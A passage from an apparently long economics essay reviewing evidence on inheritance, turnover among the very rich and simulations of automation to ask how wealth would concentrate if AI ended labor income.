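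The saving rates might also stop being equal if wages disappeared, because small shareholders would have to sell shares to cover their basic spending.

### What heirs do with the money

If heirs spent what they inherited, fortunes would disperse however high returns were. Nekoei and Seim (2021), in *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?*, studied whether they do, using records on 1.46 million Swedish heirs. To separate the effect of inheriting from those of stock market booms and aging, they compared people who lost a parent between 2000 and 2004 with people of the same age and education who lost one between 2008 and 2012. The wealth of the two groups had moved in parallel until the earlier group inherited.

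The average heir was 48 and received about 58,000 kronor ($6,700), which added 10% to their wealth. Seven years later, half of the inheritance was gone, and Nekoei and Seim estimate that the average heir uses it up within a decade. Heirs who were already in the richest 5%, or whose inheritance was among the largest 5%, still had almost all of theirs.

The records don't support the explanation that rich heirs are more careful with money. Each year, heirs in every group had extra resources equal to 13–16% of what they had inherited, and they used them in similar proportions, mostly to consume more and otherwise to work less. But ordinary heirs got about half of this money by running down the inheritance itself, while rich heirs got nearly all of it from returns. Ordinary heirs kept more of their money in bank accounts, while rich heirs held more shares and property and also earned higher returns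 within each type of asset.

Nekoei and Seim therefore conclude that returns explain why only rich heirs keep their inheritances. That is correct as accounting, but the result depends on the period. Swedish shares and houses did so well that the average heir would have doubled an inheritance in seven years by investing it in the same mix of assets as the rest of their wealth. An heir who withdraws a seventh of the original inheritance each year and earns 5% on the rest runs out in about nine years. At that return, rich heirs would also have lost their inheritances unless they spent less.

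High returns are a reasonable guess for a post-labor economy, so the Swedish boom years may be more relevant than they look. In that case, the important choice for an heir would be between owning companies and holding cash. Ordinary heirs could easily move from cash into shares, and an AI adviser would presumably tell them to, although people with little wealth would still need some cash for near-term spending.

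The small size of the inheritances is a worse problem. The average inheritance was worth 30% of a year's pay, so it would replace an heir's earnings for less than four months. Swedish heirs could take years to spend it because their pay continued. An heir with no other income would use it up before any difference in returns could have much effect on their wealth.

### Why inheritance narrows the gaps and then widens them

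According to an earlier Swedish study, *Inheritance and wealth inequality* (Elinder, Erixson and Waldenström, 2018), inheritance makes wealth more equal. The study covers everyone who inherited from the 168,000 Swedes who died between 2002 and 2004, except surviving spouses and children under 18. Adding each inheritance to the heir's existing wealth lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.80 to 0.75. The richest tenth's share fell from 55.9% to 52.3%, and the poorest half went from owing slightly more than they owned to holding 2% of the total.

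Heirs in the top tenth by wealth inherited 193,000 kronor on average, about a twentieth of what they already had. Heirs in the fourth tenth from the bottom inherited 64,000, which was more than their entire previous wealth. The law also helps limit inequality, because in Sweden, as in most countries, nobody inherits a parent's debts.

The two studies use the same wealth register and some of the same deaths, and their findings are compatible because inheritance can narrow relative wealth gaps at first and widen them later. If a poor heir with $10,000 inherits $20,000 and a rich heir with $1 million inherits $100,000, the rich heir goes from 100 times as wealthy as the poor heir to about 37 times. If the poor heir then spends the $20,000 and the rich heir keeps the $100,000, the ratio rises to 110. Elinder and colleagues mostly observed heirs for the first two years, and a check on a different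 dataset suggested that the effect lasted for at least five. Even within this window, the fall in the Gini was nearer 5% than 7% once heirs had started to spend and invest. Nekoei and Seim followed heirs for longer. The ratio between the 99th percentile and the median fell from 26 to 22 when people inherited, and was almost back to 26 after seven years. Less precise data suggest that after a decade wealth was more unequal than it would have been without inheritance.

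Would the equalizing stage occur without wages? Nekoei and Seim derive a condition that helps to answer this. Inheritance lowers the share of the richest fraction θ of heirs if

(1 − θ)(*S_W* − θ) > (α − θ)(*S_I* − θ)

Here *S_W* is the share of wealth those heirs held before inheriting, *S_I* is the share of all inheritances left by the richest fraction θ of parents, and α is the chance that an heir in the top group has parents in the top group. (This α is not the Pareto exponent.) For the richest 1% in Sweden, *S_W* is 30%, *S_I* is 24% and α is about 10%. The left side is 0.29 and the right side 0.02, so the condition holds. It would hold even if α were 100%, because inheritances are less concentrated than the wealth heirs already have.

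In a post-labor economy, heirs would own little before inheriting except gifts from their parents. The rich heirs would be the children of rich parents, so α would be close to 1. The gifts would also be about as unequal as the estates, so *S_W* would be close to *S_I*. The two sides of the condition would be nearly equal, and inheritance would no longer narrow the gap even briefly. The later stage, in which heirs to small estates spend them and heirs to large estates keep them, doesn't depend on labor income.

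### What Sweden's tax repeal changed

Before the repeal, Swedish heirs paid nothing on small inheritances and marginal rates rising from 10% to 30% on larger ones. Children paid the top rate on anything over about 670,000 kronor (roughly $78,000). The tax reached well beyond the largest inheritances, and in its last three years 43% of children who inherited from a parent paid it.

Elinder and colleagues calculated that abolishing the inheritance tax had almost no effect on the distribution of wealth among heirs. Unexpectedly, it slightly reduced inequality, with the Gini coefficient falling by an extra 0.002 without the tax. Rich heirs had paid more in kronor, but the payments were trivial relative to what they already owned. For heirs with little, the tax took a noticeable part of the only wealth they had ever received. The calculation covers only the immediate effect and leaves out any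 changes in how parents saved or gave after the tax was abolished.

Inheritance would have reduced inequality more if the government had redistributed the tax revenue. Without redistribution, inheritance lowered the Gini coefficient by 0.056. Dividing the revenue equally among all heirs would have increased the reduction to 0.068, and doing the same with a 100% tax would have increased it to 0.109. Giving the revenue from a 100% tax only to heirs with below-median wealth would have lowered the Gini from 0.80 to 0.63, assuming parents kept saving as before, which they might not.

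The tax's long-run effect on inequality depends on whom it reaches. Ordinary heirs would have spent the money within a decade anyway, so taxing them changes little. In a companion study, Nekoei and Seim found that heirs who were already wealthy kept the extra money they received after the repeal. They conclude that taxing only a few large estates reduces long-run inequality about as much as taxing a third of all estates.

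### Fortunes lost and won by accident

Two events in the nineteenth-century American South come close to an experiment in which somebody changes families' wealth and leaves everything else alone.

The end of slavery wiped out the wealth that slaveholders had held in enslaved people. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white Southern families who were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in enslaved people. By 1870 the families who had held more were considerably poorer than the others. Their sons had almost caught up with the other families' sons by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

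The sons had to make a living, but Ager, Boustan and Eriksson found that marriage and ties to other elite families mattered more to their recovery than entrepreneurship and skills passed from father to son. This matches the finding for fifteenth-century Florence, where lasting advantage was associated with marriages and political office but not with a father's trade.

Without wages, formerly rich families could still regain wealth by marrying into it. Connections would still help in part, since a well-placed family friend could offer a loan or a stake in a private company, but no longer a job. Both routes depend on someone else in the circle having kept a fortune, and both are open mainly to people who used to be rich. The roughly four million people freed in the Civil War had neither capital nor such connections. They could build wealth only through their labor, on very bad terms, and the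 wealth gap between Black and white Americans is still wide.

The second event was a windfall, an 1832 lottery in which Georgia gave away land it had taken from the Cherokee. Nearly every adult white man in the state took part, and a winning ticket was worth close to the median family's total wealth. Bleakley and Ferrie (2016), in *Shocking Behavior*, traced the descendants of winners and losers. The winners' sons were no richer, no better paid and no more literate than the losers' sons, and their grandchildren were no more likely to be in school. Nekoei and Seim cite a further result, similar to their own, that the windfall had left no trace in the lower part of the wealth distribution 18 years after the lottery.

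In both cases families drifted back toward the level of wealth they would otherwise have had. That level seems to depend on a family's earning power, habits and friends, and a post-labor economy would remove the earning power. Small fortunes would still shrink, because people can always spend a windfall, but families would rarely drift back up.

### Do families lose their wealth in three generations?

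Americans say that families go "from shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three generations", and other countries have similar proverbs. Wealth advisers often claim that 70% of rich families lose their money by the second generation and 90% by the third.

The Malmö records allow a rough check. If rich means being in the richest tenth, the estimates of Adermon and colleagues imply that about 40% of the children of rich parents were still rich, as were about 24% of the grandchildren of rich grandparents. So about 60% had dropped out after one generation and 76% after two, a little below the advisers' figures. But by this definition, the advisers' 90% is what we would see if ancestry had no effect on wealth, because 90% of all people are outside the richest tenth.

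Grandchildren of people at the 90th percentile averaged about the 57th, slightly better off than the middle. Most families leave the top, roughly as the proverb "shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three generations" has it, but they do not end up back where they started.

The saying may be less accurate for the fortunes people usually have in mind. Among the Danish children of the richest 1%, about one in six was also in the richest 1%, and some of the others would get there when their parents died. Much richer groups have too few people to study with registers. In one year's group of Swedish heirs, the two richest each owned 42 times as much as the third, enough for those two alone to change the estimated top shares.

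Rich families in Malmö lost their places partly because they spent, divided or mismanaged what they had, and partly because other people overtook them, often by saving from good jobs. Without wages, only the spending, division and mismanagement would continue. Descendants who spent their inheritance could not support themselves by working, so they would depend on relatives, a rich spouse or the state.

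## Lists of the richest people and the founders of AI companies

Population registers contain too few very rich people to show how long the largest fortunes last. The main alternative is the lists that magazines and banks compile. *Forbes* has estimated the wealth of the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982, long enough for many of the original members to die and leave their money to heirs. Wages are a trivial part of these people's income, as they would be for owners in a post-labor economy. The newcomers who displace them are a worse guide to that economy, because most of them got rich by working.

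### How fast names disappear

Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, counted 297 families on the first Forbes list, in 1982. By 2014 only 69 of them still had a member on the list, and those 69 owned 39% of its wealth. Averaged over all starting years, the families on the list in a given year own less than half of its wealth 23 years later.

Older fortunes seem to have faded faster. Arnott and colleagues tracked the wealth of the ten richest American families of 1918, 1930, 1957 and 1968 relative to GDP per head. That ratio halved every 8 to 13 years until the families dropped off the lists. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was nearly two million times GDP per head in 1918, while the only Rockefeller left on the Forbes list in 2014 had 51,000 times GDP per head.

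People can leave the list without getting poorer, which weakens Arnott and colleagues' conclusion that the rich get poorer. The wealth needed to join the list rose from $75 million in 1982 to $1.52 billion in 2014. Someone at the bottom of the 1982 list who put everything into the S&P 500 and spent every dividend would have had about $1.35 billion in 2014, too little to stay on. Arnott and colleagues estimate that the average 1982 fortune, including those that dropped out, grew about sixfold, while a passive portfolio whose owner paid no taxes and spent nothing grew 28-fold. But GDP per head grew only about fourfold, so by this estimate the fortunes of the 1982 rich grew faster than the average income, even though newcomers overtook them. The estimate is rough because it stops following families once they leave the list.

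A fortune can also drop off the list without shrinking, because heirs divide it. If 20 cousins had split $10 billion equally in 2014, each would have had $500 million, too little to make the list, though together they would have been richer than most people on it. Thirteen Rockefellers were on the 1982 list, and the family now has hundreds of members.

### What the lists get wrong

*Forbes* builds its estimates from company filings, court records and interviews. *The enduring importance of family wealth* (Korom, Lutter and Beckert, 2017) reports that researchers at the US tax authority compared estate tax returns with the *Forbes* entries of the deceased and found that the values reported for tax were, on average, about half the magazine's. *Forbes* often misses debts and may credit one person with a couple's joint assets, while executors have a reason to report low values because this reduces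 the tax. The researchers also found 26 people whose estates were large enough for the list but who had never appeared on it.

Lists of the richest people probably overstate the self-made share, because reporters can value a founder's stake in one company more easily than an inherited fortune, which is more likely to be spread over many assets. The lists also don't track people after they drop off. Zheng (2021) followed households after they left the Forbes list, because anyone who looks only at households that stay on the list misses the worst losses and overestimates how fast large fortunes grow.

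### Founders arrive and heirs stay

Korom and colleagues studied all 1,488 people who appeared on the list between 1982 and 2013. They counted a fortune as self-made only if its owner had built it more or less from scratch.

| Members of the Forbes 400 | 1982 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited their fortune | 58% | 33% |
| Grew up in a wealthy family | 56% | 29% |
| Grew up in a family with some wealth | 20% | 44% |
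| Grew up in a family with no wealth | 21% | 20% |
| Average age of the fortune | 97 years | 48 years |

Korom and colleagues summarize a similar shift found by the economists Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh. The share of people on the list who were the first generation in their family to run their business rose from 40% in 1982 to 69% in 2011. But the new fortunes mostly went to people from the middle class, and the share from families with no wealth did not rise.

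Yet heirs on the list were about 40% less likely to drop off in any given year than self-made members of the same age, wealth and industry. Heirs tended to slide slowly down the ranking, while founders more often either climbed or fell off. Korom and colleagues attribute the heirs' longer stay on the list to family control of companies and sophisticated financial advice, though their statistics can't establish the cause. Good AI advisers might make such advice common, but they wouldn't give other people control of the families' companies.

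If one newcomer in five is an heir and heirs stay on the list about 1.6 times as long as founders, heirs eventually make up 29% of the list. If four newcomers in five are heirs, they eventually make up 87%. The modest share of inherited wealth among the very rich therefore depends on new founders continuing to join the list.

### Newcomers make the top richer

Turnover among the richest people can make wealth more concentrated, though it is easily mistaken for equality. When Mark Zuckerberg joined the Forbes list in 2008, he displaced someone at the bottom, and the list's total wealth rose by the difference between their fortunes. Gomez (2016), in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality*, calls this effect displacement and measures how much it contributed to concentration.

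Gomez tracked the share of American wealth held by a fixed fraction of households, equivalent to the richest 400 in 2017. From 1983 on, that share grew by 3.9% a year. Existing fortunes growing faster than the economy contributed 1.9 percentage points, and displacement, meaning people entering and leaving the top group, contributed 2.3. Deaths and population growth subtracted 0.3. The published version, *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez 2023), likewise attributes half of the recent rise to displacement.

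The yearly contribution of displacement is approximately

(α − 1)/2 × σ²

where α is the Pareto exponent and σ is the yearly volatility of individual fortunes. This is the stable-tail formula from the models of luck, rearranged. Top shares stay constant when existing fortunes lose ground to the average at exactly the rate at which displacement adds to the top. Gomez puts α at about 1.5 and σ at 27%, which gives roughly 2% a year. The volatility is high because the very rich own few companies. Their fortunes swing about as much as a portfolio of five unrelated stocks.

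Displacement weakens as wealth concentrates, because newcomers have a wider gap to cross. It added 3.0 points a year in 1983–1993 and 1.4 in 2005–2016. Gomez attributes half of the decline to less volatile fortunes and half to α falling from about 1.8 to 1.4. If α reached 1, displacement would stop.

The rankings of the richest families have also become more stable. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, grouped the list's members into dynasties and compared the rankings of the top 200 five years apart. The rank correlation was about 0.55 in the late 1980s and above 0.7 in the 2010s, and by then fewer new families were entering the top 50 and top 100. Over the same decades, the top 50 families' share of all the wealth in the data rose from about 35% to almost 55%. Fernholz and Hagler caution that the list may have become more reliable,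 so some of the earlier movement may have been measurement error. If the trend is real, wealth became more concentrated and rankings more stable while most work still needed people.

### Billionaires in 2025 and 2026

The Swiss bank UBS, which manages money for many billionaires, publishes more recent counts of billionaires worldwide. According to finews.ch's *UBS* (2025), the bank's 2025 report reported record billionaire wealth and attributed it to successful businesses and the largest transfer of wealth between generations yet measured. UBS's *Billionaire Ambitions Report 2026* (2026) describes heirs, whom it calls multi-generational billionaires, as the fastest-growing group of billionaires.

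According to a UBS press release (2026), billionaire wealth rose by nearly 25% in a year to $19.7 trillion, while the number of billionaire heirs rose from 860 to 1,001 and the number of self-made billionaires from 2,059 to 2,301. Self-made billionaires account for 63% of the increase in the number of billionaires, although Burleigh (2026), in *The number of billionaires has hit an all-time high*, lists "nepo babies" first among the causes. Heirs rose from 29% of all billionaires in 2025 to 30% in 2026, and self-made billionaires still hold more than two-thirds of the wealth.

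Counting people also exaggerates the growth of inherited wealth. If a founder with $6 billion dies and leaves it equally to three children, one self-made billionaire becomes three billionaire heirs, though the family's total wealth is the same.

UBS identifies 440 billionaires who put large sums into what it calls moonshots, ambitious ventures with very uncertain outcomes. They own $5.6 trillion. AI accounts for nearly 40% of that, or about a ninth of all billionaire wealth. UBS doesn't report how much of this AI wealth belongs to people who were already rich before the AI boom. That share would show better than the headcount whether AI is replacing old fortunes or enlarging them.

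### When AI founds the companies

Trammell and Patel predict that new founders will stop breaking up old fortunes once AI does the founding. Suppose a start-up grows to be worth $100 billion, with 20% owned by its founders, 10% by its employees and 70% by outside investors. If AI does the founders' and employees' work, the investors can own the whole company. The $30 billion that might have gone to people who started with little then goes to people who already had money to invest.

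This would remove much of the displacement that Gomez measures, but concentration would not necessarily slow down. Existing fortunes would grow faster because their owners would receive what used to go to founders and staff. Whether or not concentration slowed, the same fortunes would stay at the top for longer.

The rich lists support part of the argument. Kaplan and Rauh think that technology has let talented, well-educated people apply their skills on a very large scale. Gomez finds that, within the same industry and year, the companies of people entering the top group file about twice as many patents as those of people already in it. If investors could rent that talent and inventiveness, an outsider could not use either to catch up with them.

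But turnover has sources besides talent. Gomez traces almost all of the volatility in top fortunes to the share prices of the companies their owners hold. People who each own a large part of one company would keep overtaking one another even if AI ran every company. Diversification would reduce this movement. With α at 1.4, cutting volatility from 23% to 10% would lower displacement from 1.1 points a year to 0.2. Some fortunes also come from monopolies, political favors or personal connections, which a rich family's AI would not automatically obtain.

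Trammell and Patel are probably right that new families would rarely join the richest, but the ranking among the richest could keep changing for a long time. Outsiders could still try to catch up by gambling what capital they had. Trammell and Patel advise them to take unusually large risks, and warn that most who try will go bust.

The transition might create more new fortunes than any earlier period did, and those fortunes would then be safer because people would no longer found companies. On this view, the heirs of today's AI founders would face far fewer challengers than the Rockefellers did.

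### Who can own an AI company

Until recently, the people who could own part of a leading AI company were mostly founders, employees and large private investors. Trammell and Patel give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in which the sultan of Oman could invest but an American saving through a workplace retirement account could not. Small investors did have indirect stakes, for example through shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Banks lend ordinary deposits to private companies, but the depositors get only interest.

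This is partly because much of an AI company's value lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess and that would lose value if the company explained it. Large investors can pay to investigate it themselves, but small investors can't, so they offer less for the shares and the company has less reason to list. Trammell and Patel expect this to raise the private share of corporate capital further. That share has more than doubled since 2000, based on the Federal Reserve data they use for nonfinancial companies. In *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a blog reply to the essay, betterthanrandom points out that far fewer companies have listed since 2021 and that the software company Databricks raised $4 billion without listing.

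AI companies have begun to go public. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public. Free Press Journal's *Global Billionaire Wealth Hits Record $19.7 Trillion* (2026) attributes the year's rise in billionaire wealth partly to successful public listings.

Once a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, a person with $100 can earn the same percentage return on them from that day on as a person with $100 million. This closes one of the gaps in returns that would otherwise concentrate ownership, but the public still misses the growth that came before the listing. If a company grows from $10 billion to $1 trillion while private and then triples in value after listing, people who invested at $10 billion have 300 times their money, and people who bought at the listing have three times theirs.

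A stock market listing also doesn't help people who have nothing to invest. If a $1 trillion company sold all its stock to Americans in proportion to the shares they already hold, the poorest half of households, which owns 0.6% of shares, would get $6 billion of it, or about $90 per household. Listing would therefore help middle-class savers much more than people with no savings, and it would work best early in a company's life, while most people still had wages to save from.

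Public shareholders may also have very little say. According to an October 2026 article in Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. So ordinary savers could come to own a majority of the stock without gaining control.

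Companies other than AI developers may also gain the most from AI. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that most of the profits from a new technology usually go to the owners of whatever complements it. Railroads, for example, benefited people who traded goods more than those who owned track. Small investors who want a share of an automated economy might therefore do better with a broadly diversified fund than with stock in a famous AI lab.

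### Giving fortunes away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, an unusually large share. Fortune notes that they can do so without losing their controlling vote. A founder with $50 billion in equity who fulfilled the pledge would have $10 billion left.

If the Pareto exponent is 1.5, losing four-fifths of a fortune multiplies its owner's rank by about 11, so the 30th-richest person in a country would become roughly the 335th. The remaining fortune would regain its old relative size in 33 years if it grew five percentage points a year faster than the average, or in about 80 years if it grew two points faster.

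Promises to give away a fortune are usually moral commitments that no court will enforce. The best-known is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Its signers promise to give away at least half of their wealth during life or at death. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, reviewed the pledge's first 15 years and found that eight of the 22 American signers who had died had kept the promise. Living signers still have time, but their fortunes often grow faster than they give. Arnott and colleagues note that Gates had announced plans to give away most of his wealth, yet he still had $80 billion on the 2014 list, the third-largest family fortune in America.

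Charitable gifts also don't necessarily disperse ownership. Much of the money goes to private foundations, which keep it invested and often remain under the donor's influence. Trammell and Patel expect foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of all income, since returns after automation could far exceed the 5% of assets that US law generally requires them to pay out each year.

Another weakness of voluntary giving is that it removes only generous families from the top. Suppose half of the richest families give away 80% of their wealth and the other half give nothing. The families who gave nothing then own 83% of the group's remaining wealth, up from half. If their children share their attitude, later generations at the top will be less inclined to give than the generation that made the pledges.

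Whether a gift creates new owners of capital depends on its form. If a founder gives $40 billion in shares to a million households without capital, each gets $40,000 in shares, which can grow and pass to their children. Spending the same sum on medical research or malaria nets might do far more good, but those households would still own no capital.

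## Simulations of automated economies

Nobody can observe an automated economy, so economists simulate them and track who ends up owning the capital. Most of these simulations use calibrated models, which means economists adjust a model's settings until it resembles a real economy. They then change one thing, such as the amount of automation, and compare the results.

Kaymak, Leung and Poschke simulate today's American economy in *Accounting for Wealth Concentration in the United States*. Their simulated households start work at 20, retire at 65 and live to 99 at most. They decide how much to work, spend and save, and they want to leave bequests. The researchers took some settings, such as survival rates, from other research and chose the rest so that the model would match American data on top earnings and wealth shares, the sources of rich people's income, the size of bequests and the link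 between parents' and children's wealth.

They then checked the model against data they had not fitted it to match. Its Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.80, against 0.84 in the household survey. The wealthiest 1% get 42% of their income from work in the model, and about 50% in the survey. The fit is good enough to justify switching off parts of the model to see what each one does.

### Why the rich are rich now

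The model matches the data only if it includes both unequal returns on savings and a few households with very high pay. About 0.8% of households are 19 times as productive as the average worker, and 0.03% are 160 times as productive. About 60% of households earn nothing on their savings, most of the others earn 6.7% a year, and one in a thousand earns 22.7%. Households usually keep the same rate of return for many years.

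| Change to the model | Top 1% share of wealth | Top 0.1% share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 15% | 0.80 |
| No extremely high pay | 20% | 8% | 0.74 |
| Bequests shared equally | 24% | 9% | 0.73 |
| Same return for everyone | 26% | 8% | 0.74 |
| Equal bequests and same return | 23% | 7% | 0.70 |
| All three | 7% | 1% | 0.62 |

The effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made, so Kaymak and colleagues averaged over every possible order. On average, extreme pay accounts for 45% of the top 1%'s share of wealth, and bequests and unequal returns account for about 20% each. Returns matter more for the richest 0.1%, and bequests and returns together explain about half of that group's wealth.

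Other economists had already matched the American wealth distribution with unequal returns alone or unequal pay alone. Kaymak and colleagues use the sources of rich people's income to test these explanations. When they removed extreme pay and raised the highest return until the top 0.1% owned as much as before, the wealthiest 1% got only 3% of their income from work, far below the real figure. When they instead gave everyone the same return and raised the highest pay, the top 0.1% of earners received 8% of all earnings, compared with 6% in reality. Their model fit both facts only when it combined unequal returns with extreme pay.

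This argument is weakest in how it defines pay. Many business owners draw no salary, so Kaymak and colleagues count 75% of the profit as pay for the owner's work. They find that their conclusions hold under other ways of measuring this pay, and even without entrepreneurs. But if an AI could run the business, that 75% would go to whoever owned the AI.

### What happens to this result when pay ends

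The experiment that cuts the top 1% wealth share from 35% to 20% reduces the pay of the highest earners, who remain well paid, and leaves everyone else's wages unchanged. It therefore doesn't show that ending all pay would have the same effect, even if unequal pay is the main source of wealth concentration. The end of labor income would remove pay inequality, but it would also leave workers such as nurses without wages to save from.

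A 20-year-old in the model with no earnings, gift or bequest would have only government payments, which total 2.7% of GDP. The households whose savings earn nothing could never accumulate wealth.

The rich would also lose some of their reasons to save. A person in the top 1% of earners has a 64% chance of still being there five years later, so people with very high pay save a lot of it for worse years and for retirement. Owners without jobs wouldn't need to save for a drop in pay or for retirement, although they might still save for their children or in case their investments did badly. The calibration gives little evidence of how much they would save, because it is fitted to the saving of people who work.

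The simulation that removes extreme pay and raises top returns is a better guide to a post-labor economy than the one that only removes extreme pay. It shows that large enough differences in returns can keep the top 0.1% as rich as they are today without high salaries.

In the same table, equalizing both bequests and returns lowers the top 1% share to 23%, hardly further than equalizing bequests alone. Unequal bequests and unequal returns reinforce each other, because a family with high returns gets much richer if its fortune stays together for several lifetimes. This result probably carries over to an economy without labor income, where bequests and returns would be the main differences left between families. A policy that broke up inheritances might therefore also achieve much of what equalizing returns would.

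Work provides between 74% and 84% of American households' market income, but only about half of the income of the wealthiest 1%. If pay vanished tomorrow and returns stayed the same, the wealthiest 1% would keep about half their income and the average household about a fifth. The share of all income going to the wealthiest 1% would rise to two or three times its current level, before any further saving or inheritance.

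### How automation raises returns

Other economists studying automation and wealth have most often adapted the model in *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022). Firms in the model combine many tasks, and automation means that machines take over more of these tasks from workers. The model treats capital and labor as neither complements nor substitutes overall, so capital's share of income rises when machines take over more tasks, but not when firms simply accumulate more machines. This avoids the argument over how easily machines replace workers, but it also means that the modelers choose how far the labor share falls.

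When machines can do more tasks, firms want more capital and the return on capital rises. In a textbook model the rise is temporary, because families save more until the return falls back to their rate of impatience. All the gains from automation then go to wages.

Moll and colleagues change one assumption by giving every family a small chance, *p*, each year of losing all its wealth, after which it has only its wages. The loss represents events such as a bankruptcy, an heir who spends everything or a parent who leaves nothing. Savers must constantly replace the lost capital, and they will do so only if the return on capital stays above their rate of impatience. The larger capital's share of income, the more there is to replace and the higher the return has to be.

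The gains from automation can then fail to reach workers. Suppose automation makes the economy 2.5% more productive, and the price of renting a machine rises by 10%. Machines account for about a third of costs, so the higher price takes up about 3.5% of output. This exceeds the 2.5% gain, so the average wage has to fall.

Higher returns also make fortunes more unequal, although every family in the model is equally patient and earns the same return. A family that hasn't yet suffered a loss sees its wealth grow each year by

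*p* × capital share

Wealth here includes the value of the family's future wages, and the capital share is net of depreciation. The formula holds because, in the long run, growth in all families' wealth must make up for the capital that unlucky families lose.

Suppose 4% of families lose everything each year. After 115 years, about 1% of families have never had a loss. If the capital share is 25%, their wealth has grown 1% a year, to about three times its starting amount. If the capital share is 80%, it has grown 3.2% a year, to about 40 times its starting amount. The families who have gone longest without a loss pull ahead of the others, and they do so faster when automation raises the capital share.

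In the long run this produces a Pareto tail whose exponent is one divided by the capital share, the same formula as for primogeniture in Stiglitz's wage economy.

### The numbers for the United States since 1980

Moll and colleagues simulated enough automation to raise the capital share from 34.5% in 1980 to 43% in 2014, matching the rise in the United States. In the model, the return on wealth rose permanently from 6.5% to 7.2%, output rose 11%, and the average wage ended 1% lower.

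The simple version of the model produces far less inequality than the United States has, so a second version adds risky investments and matches automation to the routine jobs it affected. In the second version, the measure of inequality among top incomes (one divided by the Pareto exponent) rises from 0.54 to 0.65, about three-quarters of the increase that Piketty and two colleagues estimated. If the whole distribution followed the Pareto tail, the top 1% share of income would rise from about 12% to about 20%.

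Moll and colleagues estimate that the overall return on investors' wealth has risen by between 0.5 and 2 percentage points since 1980, even though interest rates have fallen. They argue that rich investors mainly own companies, often with borrowed money, rather than government bonds, so cheaper borrowing raises their return. The rise in returns fits their theory that automation increases the return on wealth, but it doesn't show that automation was the cause, because other things, such as taxes and market power, also changed over those decades.

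This evidence covers a fall in labor's share of income of less than ten points, which leaves the share far above zero. The model's families can rebuild lost wealth because they always have a wage. Without one, a family that lost its wealth would stay poor, as would its descendants. If 4% of the remaining owners lost everything each year, the number of owners would halve every 17 years, and after 115 years about 1% of families would own everything, whether returns were high or low.

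That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because real families rarely lose everything at once, and ruined ones can marry into money or receive help. Still, it shows how much the model's moderate results depend on wages.

### When AI replaces the well paid

Earlier automation mostly replaced routine work. AI may replace better-paid work, which would make pay more equal. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *AI Adoption and Inequality*, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) adapt the model of Moll and colleagues to this case, using a British survey of 28,588 employees. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. But the best-paid tenth also own the most wealth, and hold a larger proportion of it in company shares and other high-return assets.

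The paper compares an AI wave with earlier automation of about the same size:

| Change in the Gini coefficient, in points out of 100 | Wages | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of routine jobs | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |

In this model, AI narrows pay differences but makes wealth more unequal, because well-paid workers lose some of their pay while earning higher returns on what they own. In Kaymak and colleagues' model, wealth becomes more equal when the highest pay disappears. The results differ because their model removes high pay without changing the technology, whereas here the technology that cuts high pay also raises the return on capital.

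Many well-paid workers may also become more productive with AI. When Rockall and colleagues allow for this, high wages fall less, but wealth inequality still rises markedly.

In another version, firms choose how much AI to adopt. They adopt more than before because replacing expensive workers saves more money, and wealth inequality rises further. A 15% tax on capital would then lower the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but reduce output by 26.9%. This steep trade-off depends on firms being able to keep their workers instead of adopting AI. If machines already did nearly all the work, a tax could still discourage investment, but firms could no longer respond by going back to human labor.

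The simulated change is about as large as the computerization of routine jobs, and everyone in the calibration has a job. The rise in wealth inequality therefore applies to the early part of a transition away from labor income. The survey sample leaves out entrepreneurs and the self-employed, who own many of the largest fortunes, so the results are least reliable for the wealthiest households.

### A simulation with a foreign owner

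*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* simulates many separate households, a company sector, a government and the rest of the world, with accounts in which every payment by one is a receipt for another. Some people work alongside robots and others alongside AI. The AI models may belong to a foreign owner, who collects a licence fee.

Capital and labor are gross complements in this model, so capital accumulation alone can't make output grow without limit. Automation raises capital's share of income by increasing the fraction of tasks that machines do. Newcomers with little wealth replace people who die, so no family passes down a fortune. Wage earners save part of their pay and buy shares.

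With no new taxes or payments, the simulated economy settles at a wealth Gini of about 0.63, with the top 1% owning 24% of wealth and the top 10% owning 53%, which is more equal than the United States is now. Without wages or newcomers, the same differences in returns would keep raising the top 1% share. Most of the apparent moderation therefore comes from assuming that wages and newcomers continue, the two assumptions that would be least safe in a post-labor economy.

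In these simulations, taxing income to fund a universal basic income leaves the wealth Gini near 0.63. Taxing wealth cuts it to about 0.15, even though the rich hide some assets and move others abroad. The basic income supports people's spending but gives them little chance to become owners.

The most original result is that foreign ownership drifts toward about 70% of a country's capital stock in the simulations. The country pays an AI licence fee of about an eighth of its output, and a foreign owner can use the fee to buy shares there. If the country's capital is worth three years of output, reinvesting the whole fee would buy about 4% of it every year. If the fee grows with automation to a quarter of output or more, foreigners end up owning almost all of the capital.

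Citizens of a country with no AI companies could therefore become more equal to one another while all losing ground to owners abroad. Measures of concentration within a single country would not capture this. The fee's size is an assumption, and competition between AI developers could shrink it.

### Who owns the gains from automation

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households that never die and move at random between low-skilled and high-skilled work. They save because their pay might fall and they can't insure against it. As in the models of American automation, capital and labor are neither complements nor substitutes in production.

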